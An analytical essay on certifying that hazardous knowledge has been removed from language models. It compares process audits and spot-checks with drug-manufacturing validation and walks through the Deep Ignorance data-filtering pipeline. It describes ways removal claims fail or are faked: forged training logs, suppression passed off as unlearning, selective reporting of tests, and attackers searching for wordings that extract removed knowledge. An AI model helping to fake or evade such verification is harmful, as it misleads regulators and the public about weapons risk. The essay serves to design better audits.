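# Combining Process Audits with Outcome Spot-Checks to Certify Knowledge Removal from AI Models

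## Knowledge removal and the two kinds of evidence for it

A large language model is a program that learns to write by processing an enormous collection of text, and it absorbs much of what the text contains. Some of this is hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A developer may try to keep such knowledge out of a model, or remove it afterwards, and may then want others to believe that it worked. Outsiders can check this by inspecting how the developer made the model or by testing the finished model with questions. Drug regulators and financial auditors have long combined both kinds of check, and a certifier of AI models could do the same.

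### Filtering, unlearning and suppression

Developers can't delete a fact from a model as they would a row from a database, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find the numbers that hold one piece of information and cleanly erase them. Developers have to use indirect methods instead.

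Filtering the training data is the most direct of the indirect ways to remove knowledge. A developer who doesn't want a model to explain how to enhance a virus removes papers on the subject from the training documents and trains on the rest, as the Deep Ignorance project did in 2025 with text related to biological weapons. This works only before training, so a developer who decides to filter later has to retrain the model from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model.

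Unlearning changes a model that has already learned the material. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, representation misdirection. The developer feeds hazardous text to the model and adjusts the weights until the activity that the text produces partway through the network resembles random noise. Afterwards, the model should answer questions on that subject badly but answer everything else as well as before.

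Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that remains in its weights. For example, a developer might train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about nerve agents, or place a filter between the model and the user that blocks any answer mentioning them.

Unlearning and suppression are hard to tell apart in practice, and a method's name is not a reliable guide to which one it does. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect of representation misdirection comes from noise that disrupts the model's processing when hazardous text appears, while the knowledge itself stays in place. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a starker case. Its system drafts every answer with the original, unaltered model and discards drafts to which that model assigns a much higher probability than an unlearned copy does. The paper presents this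 as unlearning, but by the definition above it is suppression. All the target knowledge remains as residual knowledge, meaning knowledge still present after removal whether or not ordinary questions reveal it.

### Records and capabilities

Unlearning began as a way to protect privacy and copyright, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Researchers did not develop it with weapons in mind. The typical case was a person invoking the right to erasure in European data-protection law. In that case, the developer has a definite set of records to remove, and the ideal result is clearly defined as the model the developer would have got by training from scratch without them.

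Much of the theory measures success by closeness to that retrained model. In the standard definition, which Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, set out in order to criticise, an unlearning method passes if for every set T of possible models

P(unlearning gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in T) + δ

and the same holds with unlearning and retraining exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are statistically the same. "Certified unlearning" in the research literature means a proof of this sort. No institution stands behind it, and Alkhatib and colleagues note that such proofs exist mainly under restrictive assumptions, such as linear models.

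Such a proof would be worth showing to the person whose records were removed, but it would not show that the model lacks a capability. The definition only compares the model with a retrained one, and it puts no limit on what the retrained model can do. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse among them. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had released their own photographs in which he appears.

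In the case of weapons, a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, as Bogen and colleagues observe, and removing all of that chemistry would ruin the model for legitimate users. Barez and colleagues distinguish facts, which may sit in a few identifiable documents, from capabilities, which arise from many facts in combination. A model may therefore rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless facts, and a user can supply a missing fact in the prompt, so removing documents doesn't prove that a capability is gone. The reverse inference also fails, because a model that is useless to a poisoner might still carry traces of someone's medical records.

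### What a certificate would assert

A certificate that hazardous knowledge has been removed would have to name the knowledge that should be absent and one exact model, since further training can change what a model knows. It would also have to state how much effort recovering the knowledge would take. The interim report sets a demanding ideal in which the unwanted behaviour does not return under knowledge-extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as questions in a foreign language, or after small amounts of further training.

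The right wording depends on the reader. In the privacy case, the reader is usually the person who asked for deletion, and Tiwary and colleagues argue that the provider owes them evidence. When the knowledge removed is virology, no individual has requested the removal, and the readers are a regulator who must decide about a release, a company that wants to build a product on the model and, indirectly, everyone else. Suppression might be enough for someone who only uses the model through the developer's service, but not for someone who fears what others could do with downloaded weights, because the output filter stays on the developer's servers.

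No regulator appears to issue such a certificate at present. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) reviews the European Union's AI Act for duties that unlearning could help a developer meet. It lists six uses, from improving accuracy to respecting copyright, but no certificate of removal. The use most relevant to hazardous knowledge is reducing the risks of what a model generates, which could help makers of the riskiest general-purpose models meet their duty to "mitigate" systemic risk.

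A regulator would also lack an agreed test for unlearning. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found no standard framework for verifying it. They report that a model can pass one criterion and fail another, which leaves a provider free to publish only the result it passed. In 2026, Tiwary and colleagues scored eleven unlearning methods and found that none did well on all four of their criteria: forgetting, retained ability, resistance to attackers who try to detect the deletion, and evidence that the deletion took place.

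### Inspecting the process

The removal pipeline is the documented sequence of steps a developer takes to keep knowledge out of a model or remove knowledge it has already learned. These steps include data filtering, training, any unlearning and the developer's own checks. In a process audit, an outsider reviews records, code and data samples, interviews staff, and judges whether the pipeline is well designed and whether the developer followed it.

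*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that only a process audit could verify claims about training data, though it can look like a poor substitute for examining the model itself.

A model learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the weights should move to reduce the error on each one, and moves them by the average. Because only the average counts, two different batches can produce almost the same step. Suppose a developer has promised to remove one record. The developer can find every batch in the training log that included the record and replace it with a batch that doesn't, but that would have moved the weights by nearly the same amount. The result is a log of a training run that never used the record but ends in exactly the model the developer already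 had. Thudi and colleagues, who call this forging, argue that if the same weights can come from data with or without the record, inspecting the weights cannot show which data the developer used.

A developer who kept records of a model's training can respond to a request to remove data by editing the records so that the data no longer appears in them, while leaving the model unchanged.

Large batches make forging easier, because an average over many examples varies less. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single example and b is the batch size, the chance that a batch's average differs from the mean by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²), which goes to zero as b grows. Thudi and colleagues also tested forging on a small scale. They trained a simple image classifier on handwritten digits, drew many substitute batches at random and kept the best. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights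 after the forged step were within about 10⁻⁶ of the weights after the true step.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the developer used a particular algorithm. The developer needs a procedure with the properties that ensure removal, and evidence that outsiders can check to confirm the procedure ran. A training log alone isn't enough, because it can be forged. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes later attempts to provide better evidence using secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation ran as described without revealing the data. Thudi and colleagues had already noted that although a proof of computation shows which data went in, a developer could run the honest computation on forged batches, so an auditor also has to control where the data came from.

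Others think the threat is smaller than it looks. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that data points that can imitate a given update are extremely rare. Under mild assumptions, their share of the space of possible data shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the permitted error, d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. A forger would therefore need unusual-looking data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. They also cite experiments in which forged batches left larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training does. The size of the threat thus depends largely on how small a discrepancy the auditor is prepared to question.

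Hazardous knowledge gives a further reason to discount forging. The probability argument of Thudi and colleagues assumes that the substitute data come from the same distribution as the original. That is reasonable when a developer drops one handwritten 7 among thousands, but much less so when the developer claims to have dropped every document on enhancing viruses, because the remaining batches contain little that resembles what they would have to imitate. A certifier worried about weapons also doesn't care which documents went in, since a model that can explain how to enhance a virus should fail regardless of the log. But a certifier who wants to rely on the pipeline, for instance to test less, still has to inspect it, because a good test result doesn't show that the developer ran it.

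A process audit is not enough on its own, because a developer can follow the procedure exactly and still leave the knowledge in the model. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) notes that for many approximate unlearning algorithms, faithful execution does not guarantee complete removal, even if everyone is honest. Filters also miss documents, and CommonCanvas shows that knowledge can remain even when a filter works as intended. Bogen and colleagues expect that judges and policymakers will often have to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps. A process audit can answer that question, but it can't establish whether the steps worked.

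### Testing the result

A spot-check tests a finished model, chosen by sampling, for knowledge it should not have. The tester gives the model probes, which are individual test items such as questions. To avoid circulating instructions for making weapons, testers usually probe for safer knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Alkhatib and colleagues would judge knowledge removal entirely by a model's outputs. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee against revealing private facts about that person over one that never trained on the data but may reveal such facts anyway. The guarantee they have in mind is a statistical bound on how often the deployed model produces unwanted content, which has the merit of addressing what people fear.

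In the main example, the bound is calibrated on a sample of inputs and holds for new inputs only if they are statistically interchangeable with that sample. An attacker who searches for a question that draws out the removed knowledge deliberately breaks this condition, and an attacker who retrains the model is no longer using the model that was tested. Good behaviour is also only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found traces of supposedly forgotten data inside models that did well on standard output tests. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that even training a model to match the outputs of one that never saw the data does not guarantee robust removal.

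Then there is plain sampling error. Suppose that a fraction p of all the questions one could ask on a forbidden topic still draw a correct answer. A single random question misses the defect with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 100, this comes to about 87%, so roughly one spot-check in eight would find nothing wrong. The same formula applies when the samples are documents from a filtered dataset or models from a developer's range. It assumes that the draws are independent and that the tester recognises every defect drawn. It also treats p as the rate at which the model shows the knowledge, which suppression can push close to zero without removing any of it from the weights. In that case, no realistic number of ordinary questions will reveal it.

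### When the two checks agree and when they don't

A certifier who carries out both checks can get four results.

| Process audit | Spot-check | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The removal probably worked. The remaining doubt concerns knowledge that the probes could not draw out and mistakes common to both checks. |
| Pass | Fail | The developer followed the pipeline and the pipeline was not good enough, or the auditor missed something. |
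| Fail | Pass | The knowledge may be absent by luck, hidden by suppression, or outside what the probes covered. |
| Fail | Fail | The model very likely holds the knowledge, and there is no basis for a certificate. |

The two mixed results need different treatment. When the audit passes and the spot-check fails, the model has produced something it should not be able to produce, and the passed audit cannot outweigh that evidence. The certifier should first rule out a faulty test, such as one with questions a model can answer by guessing or from biology it is permitted to know. If the failure stands, it counts against the pipeline as well as the model, and so against every other model from the same pipeline.

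A failed audit with a clean spot-check is harder to interpret. The failure may be trivial, such as a missing signature, or it may mean that nobody ran the filter on a third of the data. Neither failure is direct evidence of what knowledge remains in the model. But the certifier has lost the reason to believe that the clean result extends beyond the questions asked, and can rely only on the detection formula and its assumptions. In the example above, a model that still answers one forbidden question in fifty has a 13% chance of producing a clean result, and a much higher chance if the developer has only trained it to withhold the knowledge.

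## How drug regulators combine process validation with batch testing

Drug manufacturers have long combined evidence about a process with tests of its product, partly because they cannot test every unit they sell. A laboratory has to open a vial of injectable medicine to find out whether it is sterile, and then no patient can use it. Manufacturers therefore test only a few vials and rely on evidence about how the factory made the rest.

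### Three stages of validation

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Process Validation* (2011) is the main American guidance on how drug manufacturers can show that a process works. It defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through routine production, to establish scientific evidence that the process can consistently deliver a good product. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers are legally required to validate their processes. Under the federal drug statute, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker's methods fall short of good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself would pass testing.

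In the first stage, process design, the manufacturer runs planned experiments in the laboratory and the pilot plant to find out which ingredients and operating conditions affect the product. Some experiments vary several of these at once, because two changes that are harmless separately may do harm together. The manufacturer uses the results to set limits for each step and decide what to monitor.

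In the second stage, process qualification, the manufacturer tests whether the design works in the real factory. It first checks that the equipment holds its settings under realistic loads and through stoppages and restarts. In the next step, performance qualification, the usual staff follow the usual procedures to make batches at commercial scale, and the manufacturer samples them more heavily than it will later. A written protocol, approved beforehand, sets the tests, the number of samples and the criteria for passing. The manufacturer can't drop an unfavorable result without a documented scientific reason. Small-scale data can add support, but the FDA wants the decision to start selling to rest on commercial-scale batches.

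The third stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as production does. Qualification cannot cover every source of variation that will affect the process, so the manufacturer keeps collecting data on materials, process and product and looks for trends. The manufacturer continues the heavier sampling until it has enough data to estimate how much the process varies, then sets a routine level.

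A removal pipeline could go through the same stages. A developer would first train small models on differently filtered data to learn which filter settings matter. It would then lock the pipeline, run it at full scale, and check that run against criteria written in advance. Afterwards, it would monitor the pipeline for drift as new sources of text come in. Writing the criteria in advance would stop the developer from reporting only the tests its model passed.

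### Why manufacturers still test each batch

According to the 2011 guidance, inspecting and testing products is not enough to adequately assure quality. This is largely because a small sample can easily miss rare defects. An FDA page on manufacturing practice gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand is defective, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but by the detection formula the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. A larger sample would have a better chance, but testing uses up the tablets. Process controls, by contrast, apply to the whole batch.

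Even when a manufacturing process has been validated, American regulations require a laboratory to determine, before release, that each batch meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of every active ingredient. Validation shows that a process can make a good product, but a particular batch may still be bad, for example because someone loaded the wrong ingredient. Batch tests are good at catching that kind of mistake because it affects the whole batch, so almost any tablet will reveal it. They are bad at catching defects that affect only a few scattered units, as microbial contamination often does.

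### What the sterility test can detect

In a sterility test, the laboratory puts the contents of sampled units in a growth medium and checks whether microbes grow. A typical sample is 20 units. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the chance that the sample includes a contaminated unit is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of 299 units.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one | Units needed for a 95% chance |
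|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | About 3 million |

The FDA's 2004 guidance on sterile drugs shows how batch testing can miss contamination. If ten units in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated and 20 units are tested for sterility, the batch has a 98% chance of passing.

These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every contaminated unit it opens. It may miss some, because the medium supports the growth of some organisms and not others. Under the European Pharmacopoeia, as quoted in BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022), a satisfactory result therefore means only that the laboratory found no organism in the sample it examined, under the conditions of the test. The result of a spot-check on a model is likewise limited to the sample examined and the test conditions.

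### Releasing a batch without the test

For drugs sterilised in their final container, the sterility standard is far stricter than the test could confirm. The United States Pharmacopeia, the official collection of American drug standards, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit is not sterile (chapter *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*, 38th edition, since revised). To confirm this by sampling, a manufacturer would have to destroy about three million units and find no contamination.

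Manufacturers calculate the figure instead, from the rate at which heat kills microbes. The time that kills 90% of a population under given conditions is called its D value. A population of N₀ organisms heated for t minutes leaves an expected

N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

survivors. A companion chapter, *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, works through a case in which D is 1.5 minutes and the cycle lasts 12, so that the population falls tenfold eight times over. If a unit starts with 100 organisms, the first two of those reductions bring the expected number down to one, and the remaining six bring it down to one in a million.

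The calculation's accuracy depends on the D value. To measure it, manufacturers place a known number of spores of a heat-resistant bacterium among the goods in a fully loaded steriliser and count how many survive. The spores must be harder to kill than the microbes naturally on the product. The manufacturer can then assume those microbes are equally resistant, which overestimates how many would survive.

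Once a manufacturer has this evidence, regulators may let it skip the sterility test. In parametric release, the manufacturer releases a batch if the steriliser's records show that temperature, time and other critical settings stayed within validated limits. The FDA first approved the practice in 1985, for certain injectable drugs in large containers. The FDA's *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010) explains that the process data can give greater assurance than the sterility test, because the test typically detects only major errors that contaminate many units.

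Even then, every load contains a monitor, such as a strip that changes colour or a vial of spores, that provides direct evidence that the load went through the steriliser. The FDA accepts this as the laboratory test that the regulations require. Manufacturers must also acknowledge that any unit later tested for sterility will pass.

Regulators have decided in advance that a passing batch test can't make up for a critical process failure. If a load misses one of its critical limits, the manufacturer must reject it or, where the approved procedure allows, process it again. The manufacturer may not release the load because it passed a sterility test. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) has the same rule. This reasoning would also apply to a model that fails its audit but passes a spot-check, at least where the audit found a failure in a step that matters, because the spot-check is the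 weaker evidence.

Both the American chapter and the European Commission's text confine parametric release to products sterilised in their final container. The American chapter also requires that scientists understand the sterilisation method very well, that its physical settings be predictable and measurable, and that tests with microbes confirm its killing power. The European Commission adds that the manufacturer should have a record of compliance with good manufacturing practice.

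That last condition excludes aseptic processing, in which the manufacturer sterilises the drug and the container separately and puts them together in a clean room. This method relies on keeping microbes out, and no later step kills any that get in, so manufacturers cannot calculate the chance of survival from a kill rate. They estimate the risk in other ways, such as running the filling line with a nutrient medium in place of the drug and counting how many containers show microbial growth.

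Filtering training data is like aseptic processing, since it tries to keep the knowledge out but does not remove any that gets through. Unlearning, like terminal sterilisation, comes at the end of the process, but nobody appears to have established anything like a D value for it. By drug regulators' standards, neither method would currently justify releasing a model without testing it.

### Viral clearance

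Makers of biological drugs face a problem closer to knowledge removal. Monoclonal antibodies and many other drugs come from living cells, and the cells or the materials used to grow them can carry viruses. The contaminant is in the source material from the start, manufacturers may not know exactly what it is, and it can cause harm at concentrations too low to detect. If a liquid contains c virus particles per litre, a sample of v litres misses all of them with probability e^(−cv). With 1,000 particles per litre, a one-millilitre sample contains none 37% of the time.

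The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q5A(R2) Guideline on viral safety evaluation of biotechnology products* (2023), its edition of an internationally agreed text, combines three kinds of control. Manufacturers test the cells and raw materials for viruses, show that the purification process can clear them, and test the product at suitable points during production. For a model, these would correspond to screening the data, validating the removal pipeline and spot-checking the result.

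To show that a purification step removes viruses, the manufacturer "spikes" the liquid entering it with a large, known quantity of live virus and measures how much comes out. The quantity has to be large because the natural contamination may be too slight for anyone to measure its decline. An auditor can test a knowledge-removal pipeline in a similar way, by seeding the data with documents and checking whether the filter removes them.

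The trial takes place in a separate laboratory, on a miniature version of the process, to keep live virus out of the drug factory. The manufacturer has to show that the miniature behaves like the original. For a purification column, it must match conditions such as the height of the packed material, the liquid's contact time with it, the acidity and the temperature, and then get a comparable yield and purity. The EMA guideline also advises testing under worst-case conditions.

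If the cells are known to carry a particular virus, the spike should be that virus or a close relative. Mouse leukaemia virus, for instance, stands in for the retroviruses found in rodent cells. The manufacturer also spikes with viruses it doesn't expect to find, preferably ones that resist heat and chemicals, because an unforeseen contaminant may one day enter the process. The manufacturer should generally test the process against at least three viruses with different properties.

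The result for each step is a reduction factor, the logarithm of the ratio between the amount of virus going in and the amount coming out:

R = log₁₀(V₁C₁ / V₂C₂)

Here V₁ and C₁ are the volume and virus concentration before the step, and V₂ and C₂ are the same quantities after it. A step that lets through one particle in 10,000 has a reduction factor of 4. Under the guideline, a step counts as effective if its factor is about 4 or more and at least two independent experiments reproduce the result. Factors between 1 and 3 still contribute, but factors below 1 are normally ignored because the measurement is too imprecise.

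Manufacturers add up the factors for the whole process. In the guideline's worked example, the liquid from the cells contains 10⁶ virus particles per millilitre, and making one dose of the drug takes a litre of it, which contains 10⁹ particles. If the factors total more than 15, fewer than 10⁻⁶ particles remain per dose, or less than one particle per million doses.

Adding logarithms means multiplying the fractions of virus that survive each step, which is correct only if the virus that survives one step is as vulnerable to the next as fresh virus. The guideline warns that it often isn't. Chemical treatment tends to kill most of the virus quickly and the rest slowly, perhaps because some particles sit in clumps that protect them. Manufacturers therefore have to take samples at several times and plot how much virus survives over the whole treatment, since a figure from the first few minutes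 would overstate the treatment's effect.

The total can greatly overstate how much virus the treatments kill. In an invented example, one particle in 10,000 sits in a clump that neither of two chemical treatments can penetrate, and each treatment kills practically everything else. Tested separately on fresh virus, each would earn a factor of 4, for a total of 8. Starting from 10⁸ particles, the manufacturer would expect one survivor, but the same 10,000 clumped particles would survive both treatments. A third such treatment would add another 4 to the total and remove nothing. The Cutter polio vaccine of 1955 also contained live virus that had survived a process meant to kill it.

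The guideline recommends using two steps that work in different ways, where feasible. Detergent destroys viruses that have a fatty outer envelope, but not those without one, such as parvoviruses. A fine filter holds back viruses by size, with or without an envelope. At least one step should be effective against viruses without an envelope.

Manufacturers can sometimes reuse results from earlier products instead of repeating the experiments, if they understand how the step works and can show that the new product doesn't interfere with it. They should then allow a wider margin. For example, the detergent Triton X-100 has inactivated mouse leukaemia virus at a concentration of 0.2% across a range of products, but the guideline recommends 0.5% for manufacturers that skip the experiment on their own product.

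Even a well-run study has limits, and the guideline says that such studies do not establish safety by themselves. Virus grown in a laboratory for spiking may clump differently from virus that arises in the tank. The small-scale process may differ from the full-scale one despite careful design. A logarithmic reduction also never reaches zero. If a millilitre contains 10⁸ infectious units, a reduction of 8 log₁₀ still leaves one.

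### Reduction factors for knowledge

Reduction factors would be useful for describing data filters. A filter that fails to remove 1% of hazardous documents (its miss rate) has a reduction factor of 2. Two such filters in a row would have a total of 4 and let through one hazardous document in 10,000, provided that their misses are independent. If one filter searches for keywords and the other is a classifier trained on documents the first one caught, both may miss a paper that describes the same experiment in unusual words. Such papers would be the equivalent of the clumps. Seeded documents could mislead, as laboratory virus does, if the auditor writes them in a more obvious style than real papers.

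A developer couldn't complete the calculation, because there is no known way to convert a number of documents into a model's capability. Virus particles can be counted, and the expected number per dose gives some indication of the danger to a patient. But one surviving review article may teach a model more than a hundred stray paragraphs would, and as Barez and colleagues observed, a model may also assemble a dangerous capability from facts that no filter was meant to catch. A total factor of 4 would describe the filters well, but the certifier would still have to guess what the model can do.

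Under the guideline, manufacturers should state whether each step removes the virus or inactivates it. Either is acceptable for a drug, because a virus whose envelope has dissolved does not recover. A certifier of unlearning would need to know whether a method removes knowledge or suppresses it, and the difference would matter more, because suppressed knowledge can return with further training. Manufacturers must also check that a low virus count isn't an artefact of the measurement. Laboratories count virus by its effect on living cells, so the count may be wrong if the drug or its buffer interferes with the cells. Tests of a model have a similar problem, because a low score may mean that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed.

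### Where a model differs from a batch

Some of the drug regulators' reasons for distrusting tests don't apply to models. The pharmacopoeia allows a weak sterility test because no one can examine every unit without destroying it. Asking a model a question does no damage, and a tester can ask 3,000 as easily as 20. Every copy of a set of weights is also identical, so a result for one copy holds for all of them, and the statistics of sampling vials from a batch don't apply.

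Testing a model raises a similar sampling problem, but the tester samples questions instead of vials. A random sample of vials resembles the vials patients will receive. If one vial in a million is contaminated, a patient who receives a vial has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a contaminated one, and nothing acts to raise that chance. Suppose instead that one wording in a million draws hazardous knowledge out of a model. A tester who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 0.3% chance of finding one that works. Someone who uses a program to try a million has a 63% chance, or more if the program learns from near misses, and any wording they find will work on every copy of the model.

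A one-in-a-million standard for an injectable drug therefore means a very low rate of harm across many patients, but for a model it may only measure how long an attacker has to search. A model's certificate would do better to state the standard as search time.

Drugs also have specifications that a laboratory can measure, such as the amount of active ingredient in a tablet, whereas there is no agreed measure of hazardous knowledge. The FDA considers operating limits and monitoring during the process essential when limits on sampling or detection make a property hard to measure, or when the product is too complex to characterise well. Both descriptions fit a language model, which seems like a good argument for relying on the process audit.

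But the FDA can rely on the process in those cases because scientists know what the process does. Heat, for example, kills spores at a rate that can be measured repeatedly. Nobody can yet use the settings of a filter or an unlearning method to predict how much knowledge will remain in a model. Removal is also hard to test, so a certifier would be unwise to rely on process audits or outcome tests alone.

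Scale is also a difficulty because performance qualification requires batches made at commercial scale before the first sale. A drug factory can make several such batches, but an AI developer may train only one model of the largest size in a generation. The developer would then have to qualify its pipeline on the same run that makes the product.

In rare cases, such as drugs for very small groups of patients or radioactive drugs that decay quickly, the FDA lets a manufacturer sell a batch before it has finished qualifying the process. The batch must still pass its own release tests, and the manufacturer has to follow up complaints quickly and take corrective action if the qualification later turns up problems. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers could accept similar terms, because it can withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw them,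 and the users who discover that the hazardous knowledge is still there are the least likely to report it.

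## What a process audit of a removal pipeline examines

A process audit judges the pipeline's design and whether the developer followed it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes both judgements as ordinary practice in corporate auditing. Few AI developers have published enough for an outsider to attempt either. The main exception is O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who built a pipeline for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and released the code and the models.

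### The target and the data

O'Brien and colleagues defined the target knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on six subjects, such as dual-use virology. Its makers also supplied 24,453 scientific papers that contain this knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. The target knowledge is a fairly harmless proxy for what a weapons maker would need.

An auditor would ask for the written definition and the name of whoever approved it, because every later figure depends on that definition. If a dangerous technique falls outside the six subjects, letting it through the filter does not count as an error under that definition. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to set the boundary themselves.

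The auditor also needs an inventory of the training text. The main training run used 409,935,485 web documents. A shorter stage called annealing followed, with 89,061,637 documents and a much larger share of science. For each stage, the number of documents that entered the filter, minus removals and plus replacements, should equal the number that reached training. If someone added a source after the filter ran, the totals would not match.

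### The keyword list

To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the hazardous papers and extract scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list has 6,178 terms and flags any document that contains two or more. It flagged 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

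Even this careful account contains inconsistencies that an auditor would question. The main text gives the number of papers that supplied the terms as 24,453, but an appendix gives 15,231. Setting some papers aside for testing explains part of the gap, but the three groups in the appendix total only 20,119. The paper also describes the trigger both as "two or more" terms and as "more than two". These are probably writing errors, and the code would show which trigger was used. The auditor should therefore ask for the list and code actually used, each with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

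The reported recall, the share of hazardous documents that the list flags, is 98%. That figure comes mostly from papers in the WMDP collection and versions of them that a language model rewrote as articles, lectures and exams. The researchers then added about a thousand real web pages that Llama had labelled hazardous, and recall rose from 98.02% to 98.21%. But they had drawn those pages from documents the list had already flagged, so the list was certain to catch them all, which accounts for the rise.

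The 98% is therefore weak evidence about forum posts that paraphrase a paper without its vocabulary. To learn about such posts, the auditor would need labelled web pages that someone chose without using the list.

### The classifier

Documents that the list flags can go to a classifier, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The researchers do not report the classifier's recall at that threshold, but they report that a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02% of the annealing documents instead of about 5%. An auditor would ask how the miss rate changes with the threshold and check the configuration file for the value the developer used.

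The paper compares two main versions of the pipeline. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the list flags, about 34.5 million from main training and 8.3 million from annealing. The weak filter does the same in main training but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removes about 4.4 million documents (4.96%).

To audit the weak filter, an auditor needs records of which documents were replaced and repeated, as well as which were removed. To keep the share of science steady, the researchers replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared. If the classifier missed something hazardous, it would be in that group. The filtered models also trained on part of their data more than once, to match the length of the unfiltered run, so a missed document could have been used twice.

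In random samples of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data, O'Brien and colleagues found virology papers, but also an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a question about protecting software from copying. Reading removed documents can reveal unnecessary removals but not documents the filter missed. The researchers did not measure either kind of error on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They also trained the classifier only on English text, although the annealing data included translation exercises.

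The most compute-intensive version of the filtering added 0.83% to the computing used for training, and the weak filter added 0.61%. A full run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An auditor can use this to check roughly whether the filter ran at all, since the developer's computing logs should show a job of about that size.

### How many hazardous documents get through

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous. The keyword list catches 98% of the hazardous documents, and the classifier catches an assumed 95%. The number of hazardous documents that remain depends heavily on how the developer combines the two filters.

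| Rule for removing a document | Share of hazardous documents missed | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The list flags it | 2% | 200 |
| Both flag it, with independent errors | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% | 690 |
| Either flags it, with independent errors | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% | 10 |
| Either flags it, but the classifier misses everything the list misses | 2% | 200 |

In annealing, the weak filter follows the "both" rule, which removes a document only if the list and the classifier both flag it. Adding the classifier therefore saves harmless text but also lets more hazardous text through. Under this rule, it hardly matters whether the errors of the list and the classifier are independent, because between 500 and 700 hazardous documents remain however the errors overlap. Independence matters a great deal under the "either" rule, as it does for steps in viral clearance, so a developer who claims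 that only ten documents remain should have to show that the classifier catches what the list misses.

A second filter may add very little. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic that used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they also flagged any document that contained a name from a list of dangerous names, the results did not consistently improve. They suggest that the classifier was already catching most of those documents.

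Developers have reasons to prefer the "both" rule. If the list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the example, it would flag 8.42 million to catch 9,800 hazardous ones, or about one hazardous document for every 860 flagged. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, about half of the flagged documents were hazardous, but that was because the researchers had filled the test set with hazardous papers. The "either" rule would also require running the classifier on every document. Scaled up from the researchers' figures, that would take roughly 3% of training compute, which a developer could manage.

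Removing harmless text may also do less damage than expected. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the project it led, reports that removing about a tenth of the data had little effect on most general benchmarks, and concludes that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. Rathi and Radford (2026) offer some support in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that even a poor classifier could filter well if they set it to remove much more text and trained a large enough model on the rest, though the harsher filters also weakened the model's other abilities.

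Nobody knows whether 690 documents are too many. Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's labels and found that, when the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

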